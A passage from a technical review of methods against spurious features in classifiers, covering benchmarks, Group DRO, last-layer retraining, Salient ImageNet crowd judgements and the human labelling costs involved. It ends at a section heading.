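# Last-Layer Retraining and Labelled Rebalancing Against Spurious Features: Human Labelling Cost and Limits of Scale

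## Spurious features, groups and the four kinds of human work

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but does not determine it, whereas a core feature does determine the label. In a photograph of a gull over the sea, the bird is the core feature for the label "waterbird" and the sea is a spurious one. A classifier that relies on the sea will score well on photographs like this one but fail on a gull in a car park. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a medical example, in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

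In one family of remedies, people identify the spurious feature and mark which examples contain it. An engineer then rebalances the training data or refits only the network's final layer on balanced examples. The refitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor, so most of the expense is human labour.

### How a classifier comes to rely on a background

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land and 184 show landbirds on water.

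Ordinary training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the training data:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network and ℓ a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). The 240 exceptions are few enough for a large network to memorise one by one, which brings the average loss close to zero without the network having to rely on the bird.

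*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a toy problem. Each input contains a core value that always agrees with the label, a spurious value that agrees with it less reliably, and 1,200 values of pure noise. The spurious value has four times the scale of the core value, so a classifier learns it faster. With ordinary training, a linear classifier used the spurious value to separate most of the data and the noise to memorise the exceptions. A classifier using only the core value would have misclassified about one input in a hundred billion.

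Real networks behave much the same way. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds that reached 100% training accuracy even on the rarest combination of bird and background, so training accuracy didn't reveal the problem. On new images, average accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%. How much a network relies on the background depends on how well the background predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the share of training images whose background matched the bird, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 91.9% when half matched to 73.8% when 95% did and 38.4% when all did.

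Average accuracy hides this because most of the cases it covers are easy. Researchers usually weight the test results by how common each combination is in training, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images. A network that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. One classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had an accuracy of 97.3% on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

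### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To see the failure one has to split the data. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. With labels $\mathcal{Y}$ and spurious values $\mathcal{S}$, the groups are the pairs $\mathcal{G}=\mathcal{Y}\times\mathcal{S}$, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A minority group is one that breaks the usual link between label and spurious feature and is rare in training. A group label is the annotation that places an example in its group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

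$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group $g$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can compute this number without first deciding what the spurious feature is and then finding out which test examples contain it.

### The feature extractor and the last layer

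The remedies that take less work rely on the structure of a classifier. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) write a network as $m=h\circ e$. The feature extractor $e$ is every layer but the last, and it turns an input into a list of numbers. In ResNet-50, the image network that most of these studies use, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer $h$ is linear. It gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot e(x)+b_c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. For a two-class problem, ResNet-50's last layer has 4,098 adjustable numbers.

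A network might therefore fail on waterbirds on land either because $e(x)$ carries too little information about the bird, or because the information is there but the last layer puts too much weight on the entries that track the background. Refitting the last layer can fix only the second problem. Kirichenko and colleagues assume that this is the usual problem, so their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), refits the last layer on held-out data with the same number of examples from every group.

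### The four benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same four.

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to classify whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of a negation word in the second sentence. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one, but 76% of those are contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity such as a religion or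 a gender. The link is weak, as 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

The sizes below come from LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Share of training | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
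| | landbird, water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |
| CelebA | not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 |
| | not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | not toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 |
| | not toxic, identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 |
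| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 |
| | neither, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 |
| | neither, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 |

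Published sources disagree on the group sizes in Waterbirds. The text of the DFR paper gives 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, and Idrissi and colleagues give the same counts. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, report 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with the table.

The Waterbirds validation set also has unusually many images from the rare groups. Its makers split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, which they could do only because they generated the images. A validation set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on such a skewed set would probably be harder and noisier.

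CivilComments exists in two versions whose scores are not comparable. The version in the table merges eight identity categories (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion) into a single yes-or-no feature and has four groups. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing classifiers on unfamiliar data, keeps the eight categories separate and pairs each with both labels, which makes 16 groups. These groups overlap, since a comment about Muslim women belongs to more than one. Averaging over a merged group can hide failures on narrower ones. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, for instance, a classifier correctly classified 60.1% of the non-toxic comments that mention Muslims, but only 44.0% of those that mention black people.

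The choice of version changes the reported worst-group accuracy considerably. Kirichenko and colleagues report 70.1% for DFR on the 16 groups, while LaBonte and colleagues list DFR at 78.8% in a table for the four-group version. Even specialists mix the versions up. LaBonte and colleagues count the DFR paper among the users of the four-group version, although that paper describes scoring on 16 groups.

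### Group DRO: a group label on every training example

Before last-layer retraining, the leading remedy was to change what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss on the worst group, a method known as group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

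The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, then scales each example's contribution to the parameter update in proportion to its group's weight.

With standard settings, group DRO did surprisingly little. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed at 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any group for the method to rebalance. Group DRO began to work once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting every example, either by penalising large parameters much more strongly or by halting training early. In their final comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, and lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

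Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 labels, but the trained network needs none. DFR draws its balanced examples from the CelebA validation set, which has 19,867 examples.

### Four kinds of human work

Comparisons like that one count only part of the human work. People may have to do four kinds of work, and a method that removes the need for one may still depend on the others.

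**Naming the spurious feature.** Someone has to identify what is misleading the classifier, once per feature rather than once per example. The effort is hard to estimate because it depends on who does it. In the four benchmarks, the spurious features were known before any of the methods were applied. Elsewhere, identifying them can take expertise. Izmailov and colleagues describe a chest X-ray dataset in which most images of a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is a sign of treatment, not of the disease. An approximate name may be enough. When Sagawa and colleagues gave Group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training.

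**Judging the network's internal features.** People can also look at the images that most strongly activate one entry of $e(x)$ and decide whether that entry tracks the object or something around it, as in the Salient ImageNet project. The workload grows with the number of entries and classes inspected, regardless of how many photographs the dataset holds. The inspection can help people name a spurious feature that nobody had suspected.

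**Marking which examples contain the spurious feature.** This work grows with the size of the dataset, and the effort varies enormously between benchmarks. Waterbirds needed no separate marking because the background was already known when each bird was pasted onto it. For MultiNLI, a script searches for the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". CelebA was expensive to label, though the benchmark's users don't pay for that. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that the dataset's makers attribute its 40 yes-or-no attributes to a professional labelling company and give no further detail. *Fairness GAN* (2018) has a fuller description, which mentions 50 paid participants and three months. The 202,599 images have about 8.1 million marks in total, of which the blond-hair benchmark uses two per image.

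A feature outside those 40 attributes has to be labelled separately. *Fairness GAN* added skin tone by marking one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities and copying the label to that person's other pictures. Labels can't be copied between comments in this way. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which introduced the Civil Comments data, had crowd workers rate all 1.8 million comments for toxicity but only 450,000 for identity.

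**Supplying group labels for model selection.** Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the learning rate, the regularisation strength or when to stop training. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy requires a validation set with group labels, even if training used none. This is the same annotation as in the marking job, but authors often leave it out when they describe a method as free of group labels.

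The group-labelled validation set matters more than its size suggests. Idrissi and colleagues tuned seven methods on the four benchmarks, then chose the settings again using only average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Mean worst-group accuracy fell by between 10.4 and 24.4 points, depending on the method. It fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and by 19.7 for Just Train Twice, which uses no group labels in training because it treats the mistakes of a first network as a stand-in for the minority groups.

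## Finding the spurious feature by inspecting the network

Researchers built Waterbirds with a chosen spurious feature, but nobody has a list of the spurious features in ImageNet, which has roughly 1,300 training photographs in each of 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, have people inspect the network's internal features instead of guessing at likely cues, such as water for otters, and marking every photograph that contains them. They argue that guessing and marking is too expensive on a dataset of this size and misses any cue that nobody thinks of.

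Explanations of single predictions don't help much when people don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a cue planted in one class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The study compared heatmaps, scores for named concepts, influential training images, and a control with predictions only. Participants who had not heard about the planted cue could not detect it with any of these. For those who had heard about it, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cue was visible.

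A spurious cue is hard to find partly because the engineer may be looking at images that lack it. Salient ImageNet reduces this risk by choosing the images that most strongly activate an internal feature. If that feature responds to water, the chosen images will probably all contain water.

### The Salient ImageNet procedure

Singla and Feizi started from a robust ResNet-50, meaning one trained adversarially, on images with small alterations chosen to make it fail. They used a robust network because its internal features are easier for people to interpret. One way to visualise a feature is to alter an image step by step so that the feature's activation rises. With an ordinary network, this usually produces noise or a change too small to see, but with a robust network it adds more of some recognisable pattern, such as flowers or wires. Heatmaps of the image regions that activate a feature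 are also easier to interpret for a robust network.

ResNet-50 has 2,048 internal features, so 1,000 classes would give more than two million combinations to judge. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked the internal features by their importance to each class. For class $c$ and internal feature $j$, the importance is

$$\mathrm{IV}_{c,j}=w_{c,j}\,\bar e_j(c)$$

where $w_{c,j}$ is the last layer's weight and $\bar e_j(c)$ is the feature's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to class $c$. The importance is the average amount that the feature adds to the score of the class. They kept the top five for each class. An earlier method had picked the features that best predicted the network's mistakes, but that would miss a cue that happens to give the right answer on every available image.

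The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For each pair of a class and an internal feature, they saw the five images that activated the feature most, a heatmap for each, and an altered version of each with the pattern amplified. They also saw the class name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. The workers decided whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each pair, and the feature counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background". The altered images help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

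Singla and Feizi applied the procedure to 232 classes, which they chose by combining the classes on which several networks were most and least accurate. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, did the same for the other 768 classes and found 468 more spurious pairs. They report a total of 630 out of 5,000, although the two counts add up to 628. In 357 classes, at least one of the five features was spurious, and in 15 all five were. The first such classes found were space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, where all five features were spurious.

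People have to judge pairs of class and feature because an internal feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. A feature that responds to mountains is spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski, but core for volcano and valley. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class.

The cues found in the robust network also affect the accuracy of ordinary networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of a set of drake photographs. When Singla and Feizi added moderate noise to the region of any one spurious feature, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points. Noise on the region of a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than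 noise on some core feature.

### Extending a judgement to more images

Each judgement rests on five images, but fixing a classifier takes many more. Singla and colleagues assumed that an internal feature which tracks water in its top five otter photographs also does so in photographs that activate it less strongly, and then tested this. For each pair of class and feature, they took the 260 images in the class that activated the feature most, about a fifth of the class. Workers looked at heatmaps for 15 of these, including the five with the lowest activations, and said whether all the heatmaps focused on the same thing.

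The workers confirmed 4,763 of the 5,000 pairs (95.3%). The rate was 96.5% for core features (4,216 of 4,370) but only 86.8% for spurious features (547 of 630), which are the ones practitioners want to act on. About one spurious feature in eight therefore failed the test. Singla and colleagues describe the test as a majority vote, whereas Wang and colleagues describe a rule of at least four workers out of five, yet both report 4,763 confirmed pairs.

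The test checks only whether the feature tracks one thing consistently. It does not check whether the workers were right to call that thing core or spurious, and it does not cover the other 80% of the class.

Singla and colleagues used the heatmaps to train networks that depend less on the background, an approach they named Core Risk Minimization. If $c$ is a mask that equals 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, they replace the training image $x$ with

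$$x^{*}=x+z\odot(1-c)$$

where $z$ is random noise and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The core region stays intact and the rest becomes unreliable. They combined this with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to non-core pixels. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on images with noise outside the core region rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and ordinary accuracy rose by about half a point. The method needs no group labels, but it requires training the whole network.

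### What the judgements cost

Wang and colleagues report that 137 workers did the crowd work on the 768 later classes. The workers completed an average of 140.15 tasks each and were paid $0.10 per task, which averaged about $8 an hour. The rest of the table is calculated from those figures.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 137 × 140.15 | about 19,200 |
| Judgements per pair | 19,200 ÷ 3,840 | 5 |
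| Payment to workers | 19,200 × $0.10 | about $1,900 |
| Working time | $1,920 ÷ $8 per hour | about 240 hours |
| Time per judgement | 240 hours ÷ 19,200 | 45 seconds |
| Payment per spurious feature found | $1,920 ÷ 468 | about $4 |

At the same rates, judging all 5,000 pairs would take 25,000 judgements and a little over 310 hours, and would cost $2,500. These figures exclude the engineers' time, the marketplace's fees and the validation test, which required another 25,000 answers on 15 heatmaps each.

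Most of the expense comes from asking five people. Wang and colleagues estimate that with a good interface, one person needs 30 to 40 seconds to inspect a class, or 8 to 11 hours for all of ImageNet. They also avoid adversarial training on each new dataset by keeping the internal features of a robust ImageNet network and fitting only a new last layer.

They tried this on two of the standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, they found internal features that respond only to the background. On CelebA, they found a cue that isn't part of the benchmark's design. Some features that contributed to the class "brown hair" responded to faces instead of hair, and the images that activated them most were of people with brown skin. A classifier that relies on such features would probably do badly on blond people with brown skin, and a practitioner who had balanced the data by gender alone would have no reason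 to check for this.

### Ranking images by a judged feature

Once people have judged an internal feature spurious, its activation can serve as a rough measure of how much of the cue an image contains. Wang and colleagues combine the spurious features of a class into one number, which they call spuriosity:

$$\mathrm{spuriosity}_c(x)=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j\in S_c}\frac{e_j(x)-\mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}}$$

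Here $S_c$ is the set of internal features judged spurious for class $c$, and $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ over the images of that class. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the features on the same scale. One pass of the dataset through the robust network then ranks every image in the class. Otters in water rank highest and otters on land lowest, so the lowest-ranked images serve as an approximate minority group that nobody had to label by hand.

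Wang and colleagues used the rankings to test 89 networks. For each affected class, they compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked validation images. Every network was less accurate on the low-ranked images, by between 10 and 30 points. The gap varied much more between classes than between networks, and the classes with large gaps were largely the same across networks (average correlation 0.69). This supports using one robust network to find cues for the rest, although the networks don't match perfectly. Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training makes ResNets rely somewhat more on spurious regions, a bias that Wang and colleagues accept when the aim is to find spurious features.

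To reduce the gap, they tuned only the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training images from each of the 357 classes, stopping once the gap fell below 5 points. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. They used the same internal features to choose the training images and define the gap, so the result isn't an independent test of whether the networks rely less on the cue. If an internal feature tracks something other than what the workers thought, the gap could close without the network relying any less on the cue.

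In 15.7% of the classes, however, networks did better on the low-ranked images. For the class "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-ranked images, because those contain most of a car and networks tend to classify them as cars. Many such images contain objects from more than one class. In the five classes with the strongest reversal, 80% of the high-ranked validation images did, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. A person should therefore look at the ranked images before tuning on them.

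Measurements based on the same crowd judgements can also conflict. Singla and colleagues added noise to image regions and found that transformer versions of CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, relied on spurious regions more than any other type of network they tested. Wang and colleagues used unaltered photographs and found that CLIP did better on images without the spurious cue than other networks' results would predict.

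### Principal components and a correction without retraining

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, look for a narrower kind of spurious feature, one that by itself makes a network predict the class. For example, several ImageNet networks classify a picture of a bird feeder as a hummingbird even when there is no bird in it, including when the only animals on the feeder are bees. They also classify graffiti as a freight car. Test accuracy doesn't reveal such errors, because ImageNet's test images always contain an object from one of the classes.

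Neuhaus and colleagues also replaced single internal features with combinations of them. They first multiply each internal feature by its weight for the class, giving $\psi_c(x)=w_c\odot e(x)$, whose entries add up to the class score apart from a constant. They then run a principal component analysis over the training images of the class. This finds directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The contribution of component $l$ to the class score is

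$$\alpha_l(x)=\langle \mathbf{1},v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c,\;v_l\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_c$ is the class average and $\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The class score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Salient ImageNet's importance score favours features that are active in most images of a class, and the top five often respond to much the same images. Principal components describe how the images differ from the average, so they are better at picking out a distinct subset, such as the 15% of hummingbird photographs that show a feeder.

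For each of the 128 components with the most variation, an optimiser started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise $\alpha_l$. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

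One machine-learning researcher did this for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, at 45 seconds per class, or under five seconds per component. The crowd workers would have needed more than 20 times as long for the same number of classes. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person looked only at the marked components, so nobody checked for any the researcher had missed.

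Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. They chose 100 components, each from a different class, and ranked nine million photographs from OpenImages by $\alpha_l$. For each component they selected 75 images that contain the spurious feature but not the class object. Two people had to agree on every image, which required at least 15,000 further judgements, not counting those on rejected candidates. Because they kept only images for which at least two of four reference networks predicted the class, the test set can't be used to estimate how often networks classify feeders in general as hummingbirds.

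The correction, SpuFix, needs no further labels and no training. It subtracts whatever the spurious components add to the class score:

$$s_c^{\mathrm{fix}}(x)=s_c(x)-\sum_{l\in S_c}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}$$

Here $s_c$ is the original score and $S_c$ is now the set of spurious components of the class. To correct a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in its weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class, and remove the positive contribution of that direction. The 13 hours of human work can therefore be reused for any ImageNet classifier.

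The score is the chance that a real photograph of the class gets a higher class probability than an image with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The table gives averages over the 100 classes.

| Network | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the components | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
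| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| BEiT-L/16, with pre-training on more classes | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| EVA-G/14, with pre-training on more images | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The gain from SpuFix is large on the network that supplied the components, and almost as large on the robust network from Salient ImageNet, whose score rose from 0.651 to 0.764. Ordinary networks gain less, and the best ones improve by less than a point. Some of them had already gained more from pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders and flags are classes of their own, than they did from SpuFix. ConvNeXt-L, for instance, scored 0.910 with that pre-training and 0.803 without it. Once someone has labelled the components, though, SpuFix takes almost no further effort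 to apply, and accuracy barely changes.

### How reliable the judgements are

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine Mechanical Turk workers mark whether each image contained a given concept. About 13% of the marks were wrong, even though the researchers had picked unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard".

If the workers in the Salient ImageNet study erred at the same rate and independently of one another, a majority of five would be wrong only 1.8% of the time. But most pairs are core, so even this low rate would mislabel about 80 core pairs as spurious, roughly one in eight of the 630 on the list. This is only an illustration, since the two tasks differ.

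Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an ambiguous picture can mislead several workers in the same way. For one internal feature of Alpine ibex, two workers thought the heatmap focused on the animal and three thought it focused on the mountain behind, so the feature counts as spurious by a single vote. Wang and colleagues publish the individual votes, so a practitioner could send the close cases to another judge.

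An internal feature may respond to several unrelated things, in which case classifying it as either core or spurious makes little sense. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. The same study notes that the distinction between one concept and several isn't always clear, since "airplane" and "airport" might be two concepts or one concept of aviation. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well a single concept can describe an internal feature across all images, not just the few that activate it most. The best of five automatic description methods achieved an average correlation of only about 0.2.

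That figure probably overstates the problem for Salient ImageNet. It comes from networks without adversarial training and from images of all classes, whereas the Salient ImageNet workers judged each feature using images from one class. A feature that responds to both doughnuts and carrots may well respond to only one thing in photographs of rabbits.

A related weakness does apply here. Looking at the most activating images can show what they have in common, but not whether every image with that property activates the feature. If some otter photographs contain water that the internal feature doesn't respond to, they will end up near the bottom of the spuriosity ranking, among the otters on land. Checking one description on all 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 with three workers per image. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to $0.72 by using an image-text model to choose 90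 informative images and combining the workers' answers statistically. This check is much broader than the five votes on a Salient ImageNet pair, which cost $0.50. Running it on the 630 spurious features would add only about $450, but it would need a short verbal description of each one.

**Features that people can't name or see.** *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that networks may represent things for which people have no words. The Salient ImageNet workers didn't need to name a pattern, but they did need to see whether it lay on the object. That is hard to judge for background blur or a colour cast, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the method may not work for properties without a clear location, such as gender or race. In CelebA, the heatmaps alone only highlighted faces, but Wang and colleagues could recognise the racial cue because they also compared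 the most activating images with the least activating ones.

Some automatic detectors may also need a cue that is easy to see. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) ran 13 detectors, and 10 flagged the known gender cues in CelebA, but only 5 to 8 flagged the demographic cues in chest X-rays.

Crowd workers can tell an otter from a river, but judging whether a shadow on an X-ray belongs to the disease takes a specialist. Hiring specialists may still be affordable, because medical tasks often have few classes. A task with 14 possible findings, five internal features per finding and five votes per feature would require 350 judgements, which would take between four and five hours in total at 45 seconds each.

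It is less certain whether specialists would agree. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (2026), three pathologists, each with over ten years' experience, checked heatmaps for 100 images and found that the highlighted areas matched the structures they would use themselves in 84% to 89% of cases. This is encouraging, but the pathologists were confirming that a network used sensible evidence, not searching for an unknown cue.

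Agreement also depends on how clear the categories are. *CheXthought* (2026) used kappa to measure how much doctors agree on findings in chest X-rays. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across 14 findings, kappa was 0.75 to 0.77 for pairs that included a senior radiologist, but it was only 0.23 for "Pleural Other", a catch-all for several conditions of the lung's lining. "Part of the main object" could be just as vague a category when the object is a disease with no sharp boundary.

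### Spurious features outside the top five

Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank from first to fifth, with more at the fourth and fifth than at higher ranks, so there are probably others below the fifth. They suggest inspecting more than five features per class. Wang and colleagues also say that their method finds only a subset of the spurious features.

The comparison with Neuhaus and colleagues gives some idea of how many spurious features are missing from Salient ImageNet. Of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, 46 had no spurious feature in Salient ImageNet, including hummingbird, freight car and koala. This isn't a fair estimate of the miss rate, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the classes from their own findings, used a different robust network and looked at ten components instead of five features. They therefore also computed the top five components of the network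 that Singla and Feizi had used. The bird feeder appeared among these components for hummingbird, but not among the top five single features. So the choice of what to show people matters, as well as the number of items.

The cost grows in proportion to the length of the list. At the rates that Wang and colleagues paid, inspecting ten internal features per class for all of ImageNet would cost $5,000 and take 625 hours. Inspecting all 2,048 would cost about $1 million and take 128,000 hours. Engineers can shorten the list by training a last layer that uses only a few internal features per class, or have a language model propose candidate cues. In *SpurLens* (2025), an object detector ranks images by a suspected cue, and on ImageNet people agreed with the detector on 84% of the top-ranked images and 95% of the bottom-ranked ones. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches without human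 inspection. It compares how strongly a network relies on a concept with how often the concept occurs alongside the class in unbiased data. This comparison found spurious concepts for hummingbird and freight car.

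## Marking which examples contain the feature, and how many labels that takes

Most of the fixes need examples from every group, so the number of examples that people have to label depends mainly on the rarest group. If a group makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, finding $n$ examples of it by labelling at random takes about $n/p$ labels.

### The cost of a balanced set

The CelebA validation set has 19,867 images, and only 182 of them (0.9%) show blond men. A balanced set can therefore contain at most 182 images from each of the four groups, or 728 in total. Building that set by marking the gender in every image takes about 27 labels for each image used. Labelling a random 1,000 images instead would find about nine blond men, give or take three.

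The labeller can mark fewer images if hair colour is already known, as it usually is, because it is the class label. The labeller first marks the 3,056 blond images as men or women, which finds all 182 blond men. The labeller then marks non-blond images until there are 182 men and 182 women, which takes about 370 more labels because non-blond men and women are almost equally common. The total is about 3,430 labels, or 17% of the validation set, for the same 728 images.

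Knowing the class replaces $p$ with the group's frequency within its class, so this saves the most labelling when the class is rare. The last column below makes this replacement, using the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Validation examples | Smallest group | Balanced set | Labels needed if the class is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 532 | about 540 |
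| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 728 | about 3,430 |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 45,180 | 2,111 | 8,444 | about 10,700 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 613 | 3,678 | about 52,300 |

MultiNLI would take by far the most work to label by hand. Its three classes are equally common. In one of them, the second sentence follows from the first, and only 613 of the 27,562 pairs in that class (2.2%) contain a negation word. Someone would have to read all 27,562 to find them. A script can search for negation words instead, but no script can detect a feature such as sarcasm.

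Waterbirds seems to need few labels only because its validation set is artificially balanced. In the training set, only 5% of waterbirds are on land, so finding 133 on land at that rate would mean checking about 2,600 photographs of waterbirds, more than twice as many as the training set contains.

A small dataset may contain too few minority examples for rebalancing, even if every image is labelled. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several fixes on datasets of 1,000 images, a size they consider realistic for medicine. In one version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of cases, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. A balanced training set would therefore have only 32 images, far too few to determine the 4,098 parameters in ResNet-50's last layer.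 With two validation images, accuracy on a minority group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made model selection unreliable. More labelling can't solve this problem, so someone has to collect new images.

### Predicting the feature from a few labels

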